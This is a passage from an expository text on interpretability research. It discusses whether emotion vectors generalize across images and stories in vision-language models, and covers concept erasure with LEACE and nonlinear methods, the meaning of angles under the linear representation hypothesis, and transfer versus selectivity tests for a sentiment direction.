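In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method behind Claude's emotion vectors to images as well as stories. They studied three vision-language models, which convert images into tokens and process them alongside any text. The material covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and included three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes.

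Within each model, the vector derived from stories and the vector derived from images for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either one to every image token shifted the model's predictions of the emotion on a face. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 140, and lowered that of the other emotions by 1.43. Story vectors had similar effects in all three models, and random directions had almost none. In a separate test on Qwen3-VL, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces but the predicted gender for only 2%.

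Two rather different vectors may have the same effect because later layers respond to several directions for one emotion. The steering strength, which was half the typical length of the activations, may also hide a difference between the vectors. If both push a probability close to its maximum of 1, they will look equally effective, even if one would work much better at a lower strength.

Xing and colleagues also found that removing everything along the six emotion vectors from a model's activations made the model much worse at recognising emotions in faces. Removing the same number of random directions did much less harm. The variable is therefore not confined to written stories. It may still involve language, because a model could turn a smile into something close to the word "smile" before the layer the researchers studied.

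The choice of material affected the vectors more than the choice of model. To compare two sets of vectors, the researchers correlated the similarities between every pair of emotions. The median correlation was 0.95 for different models with the same material, but only 0.66 for different material in the same model. In the vectors from RAF-DB, a collection of faces, disgust was near happiness and fear was near anger. In those from the other sources, disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise. A vector for "disgust" therefore partly reflects which disgusted faces or characters the researchers chose.

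### From one model to another

Two models' vectors can't be compared number by number, because each training run arranges its activations in its own way. The cosines between emotion vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL were close to zero, as we would expect even if both models represented emotions identically. Xing and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation, Q, that brings one model's activations X as close as possible to the other's activations X′ on the same images:

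minimise ‖XQ − X′‖, where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q preserves all lengths and angles, so the rotation can't improve the match by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

A rotation fitted to 3,000 ordinary photographs raised the average cosine between matching emotion vectors to 0.47, and one fitted to 3,000 neutral faces raised it to 0.70. Neither fit used emotion labels or the emotion vectors. Without rotation, vectors from Ministral-3 had almost no effect in Qwen3-VL. After rotation, they raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33 and 4.11, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. Vectors averaged across the three models also steered two Gemma-3 models that were not included in the average.

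In another test, the researchers fitted a rotation to five emotions and applied it to the sixth. Between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the average cosine for the sixth was 0.31. The vectors are differences from a common average, so any five largely determine the sixth, which makes this result weaker evidence than a comparison with shuffled emotion labels. In that comparison, between stories and images within a model, the real labels did clearly better than the shuffled ones in all 27 cases across three image sources, but in only four of nine for RAF-DB.

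If a vector transfers to a new model, it is unlikely to be an accident of one network. Transfer is weaker evidence that the vector represents emotion, because the models were given the same pictures. If most of the frightened people in those pictures have open mouths, every model can learn the same mixture of fear and open mouths.

### Erasing a property

Another test of separation is concept erasure, a form of ablation that aims to remove every trace of a property and nothing else. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that erasure succeeds against linear probes exactly when the two groups of texts being distinguished have the same average activations. Success here means that no linear probe can achieve a lower training loss, such as logistic loss, than one that gives every text the same answer.

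Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a property with two values, such as praise and complaint, LEACE removes a single direction.

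After LEACE erased gender information from BERT's activations for short biographies, logistic classifiers could only guess a person's gender. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before. Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised it to 3.24 bits, so researchers using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

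Even LEACE probably overestimates how much some models depend on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information with LEACE raised Pythia 12B's prediction error from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, but a program that used only token frequencies would have an error of 2.66 bits. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so some of the harm must have another cause. Perhaps the later layers receive activations unlike any in their training.

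Nor do equal averages mean that nothing is left. Suppose half of a collection consists of complaints. Three quarters of the complaints are about software, and three quarters of the praise is about restaurants. After erasure, one number remains for each text:

| | Complaint | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 3 |
| Restaurants | 0 | 1 |

Complaints and praise both average 1.5, so a logistic probe trained on this number gives every text a 50% chance of being a complaint. But anyone who knows the topic can separate them perfectly, and so can a nonlinear classifier, which can learn that 0 and 2 mean complaint and 1 and 3 mean praise.

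*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the first of these problems is unavoidable when two properties are correlated in the data. A linear method can't hide sentiment both in the whole collection and within each topic unless it also destroys the linear information about topic. Experiments with images confirmed this. In four vision networks, attributes that LEACE had erased from the activations for photographs of faces were still detectable among photographs with the same value of a second attribute. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The proof does not assume that the activations come from images, so it also applies to text.

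Hiding a variable from nonlinear probes is also hard. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), these probes can easily recover what linear methods erase. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a method that reduced the accuracy of gender probes almost to chance. But *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that earlier nonlinear methods had left gender distinguishable within each profession. Even when every probe that researchers try fails, another might succeed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear probe without doing damage, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

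The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and have access to the topic, so they may be able to use information about sentiment that remains after an attempt to erase it. If the model's replies don't change after the erasure, the model may be using that remaining information, or it may not use sentiment at all.

### What an angle between directions means

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that the angle between two directions in a model depends on a choice of inner product that training does not settle. Researchers often treat a right angle as a sign that two variables are independent. Llorente-Saguer's two directions for harmful requests are 73 degrees apart in the same layer, but this angle does not by itself show that they are almost unrelated.

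"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, the counterfactual pair "king" and "queen" differs in gender, as does the French pair "roi" and "reine". If gender has a direction, subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" should give roughly the same direction as subtracting "roi" from "reine". An ordinary probe for language might also pick up gender if French texts were mostly about men, but a direction from translated pairs such as "king" and "roi" would avoid this problem.

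To choose the next word, a model multiplies its last activations, h, entry by entry with the vector for each word in the vocabulary, and adds up the products to get a total for that word. Only these totals affect the output. Suppose h is (2, 3), and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the word vectors. The directions are at right angles, and their totals are 2 and 3. Now change the second direction to (1, 1) and h to (2, 1). The totals are still 2 and 3, but the directions are 45 degrees apart. Applying the same change throughout the vocabulary gives a model with different angles that assigns the same probability to every word. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over the other.

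An angle therefore needs a rule for multiplying two directions, which mathematicians call an inner product. The usual rule multiplies matching numbers and adds them up. Park and colleagues propose one that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as gender and language can:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

The table C records how the numbers in the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary. Under this rule, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, were further from right angles. Steering also behaved as the theory predicts. After "Long live the", steering from male to female made "queen" more likely than "king" but did not change the balance between "king" and "King". These results all concern the model's last step, and the researchers leave open how the rule would apply to the middle layers,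 where most of the evidence for sentiment comes from.

The right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online reply to this line of work, applied the same rule to emotion words in Gemma-2B. Joy and sadness came out nearly at right angles, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also came out nearly at right angles. Even random word vectors from an untrained model gave the same result.

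There are two reasons for this. The rule itself spreads the word vectors apart, and in a space with many dimensions nearly all directions are close to right angles anyway. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by

1/√d

For the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the typical cosine between random directions is 0.022. Two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of about that size in a model that had learned nothing about either. The cosines between story and image vectors, 0.15 to 0.31, are much larger, and even the lowest is about seven times the random value. But the formula assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so directions fitted to meaningless labels can have larger cosines than the formula predicts. Angles between such directions are therefore a better baseline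 for judging whether an angle is unusual.

Counterfactual pairs also don't work for every concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words captures truthfulness and that one pair can stand for several concepts. "King" and "queen", for instance, are also two playing cards. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the definition does not naturally fit a feature for a single thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Great" and "terrible" make a reasonable pair for sentiment, but it is hard to think of two words that differ only in whether the speaker wants sympathy or a repair.

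*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, the emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL are unrelated when compared directly but similar if we allow a rotation. Both comparisons are valid, so researchers who call two vectors "the same" have to specify which changes they ignore.

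### Transfer or purity

A variable could be called "separated" from the text if its direction works on new text, or if its direction carries no other information. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the second sense in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated more than 380,000 sentences with known sentiment, topic area, tense and voice (active or passive), and trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models. The probes were good at identifying one property without responding to the others, and got worse only when the correlation between two properties in the training sentences rose above about 0.5.

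Most sparse features also responded to only one property, but steering with them had much broader effects. The researchers divided each feature's effect on its own property by the sum of its effects on the others. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. For a sentiment feature, the sum covers eight other values: two tenses, two voices and four topic areas. At a ratio of 0.3, these values change on average about 40% as much as sentiment does. Some of the effect on other properties may be due to the strength of the steering, which set each feature to five times its highest normal value.

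When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The features did not interfere with each other, but each still changed several properties. This is another reason not to infer that two directions are independent because they are at right angles. Even if they also act without interfering, both can affect how formal or scientific a text sounds.

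Even a perfect variable for sentiment would carry information about anything that correlates with sentiment, so it could not literally "carry nothing else". In the collection of complaints about software and praise for restaurants, its value alone would separate software texts from restaurant texts with an AUROC of 0.75, because complaints are more often about software. A fairer standard holds sentiment fixed. Among complaints, the score should not depend on topic, style or language, and steering along the direction should not change any of them.

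Transfer is easier to demonstrate, but it is too lenient a test by itself. A direction that mixes sentiment with formality will work on any collection in which formality does not vary. A direction can also work on average and still miss most of the difference between two particular texts, as the shared direction B does. Transfer is the better test of whether a variable extends beyond the texts researchers used to find it, but to justify the name "sentiment", they also need to show that the direction is selective. Du and colleagues' eight styles would suit that test because they contain formal and casual complaints about the same events. If B measures sentiment alone, both kinds of complaint should score about the same along it, and steering along B should turn a formal complaint into formal praise.
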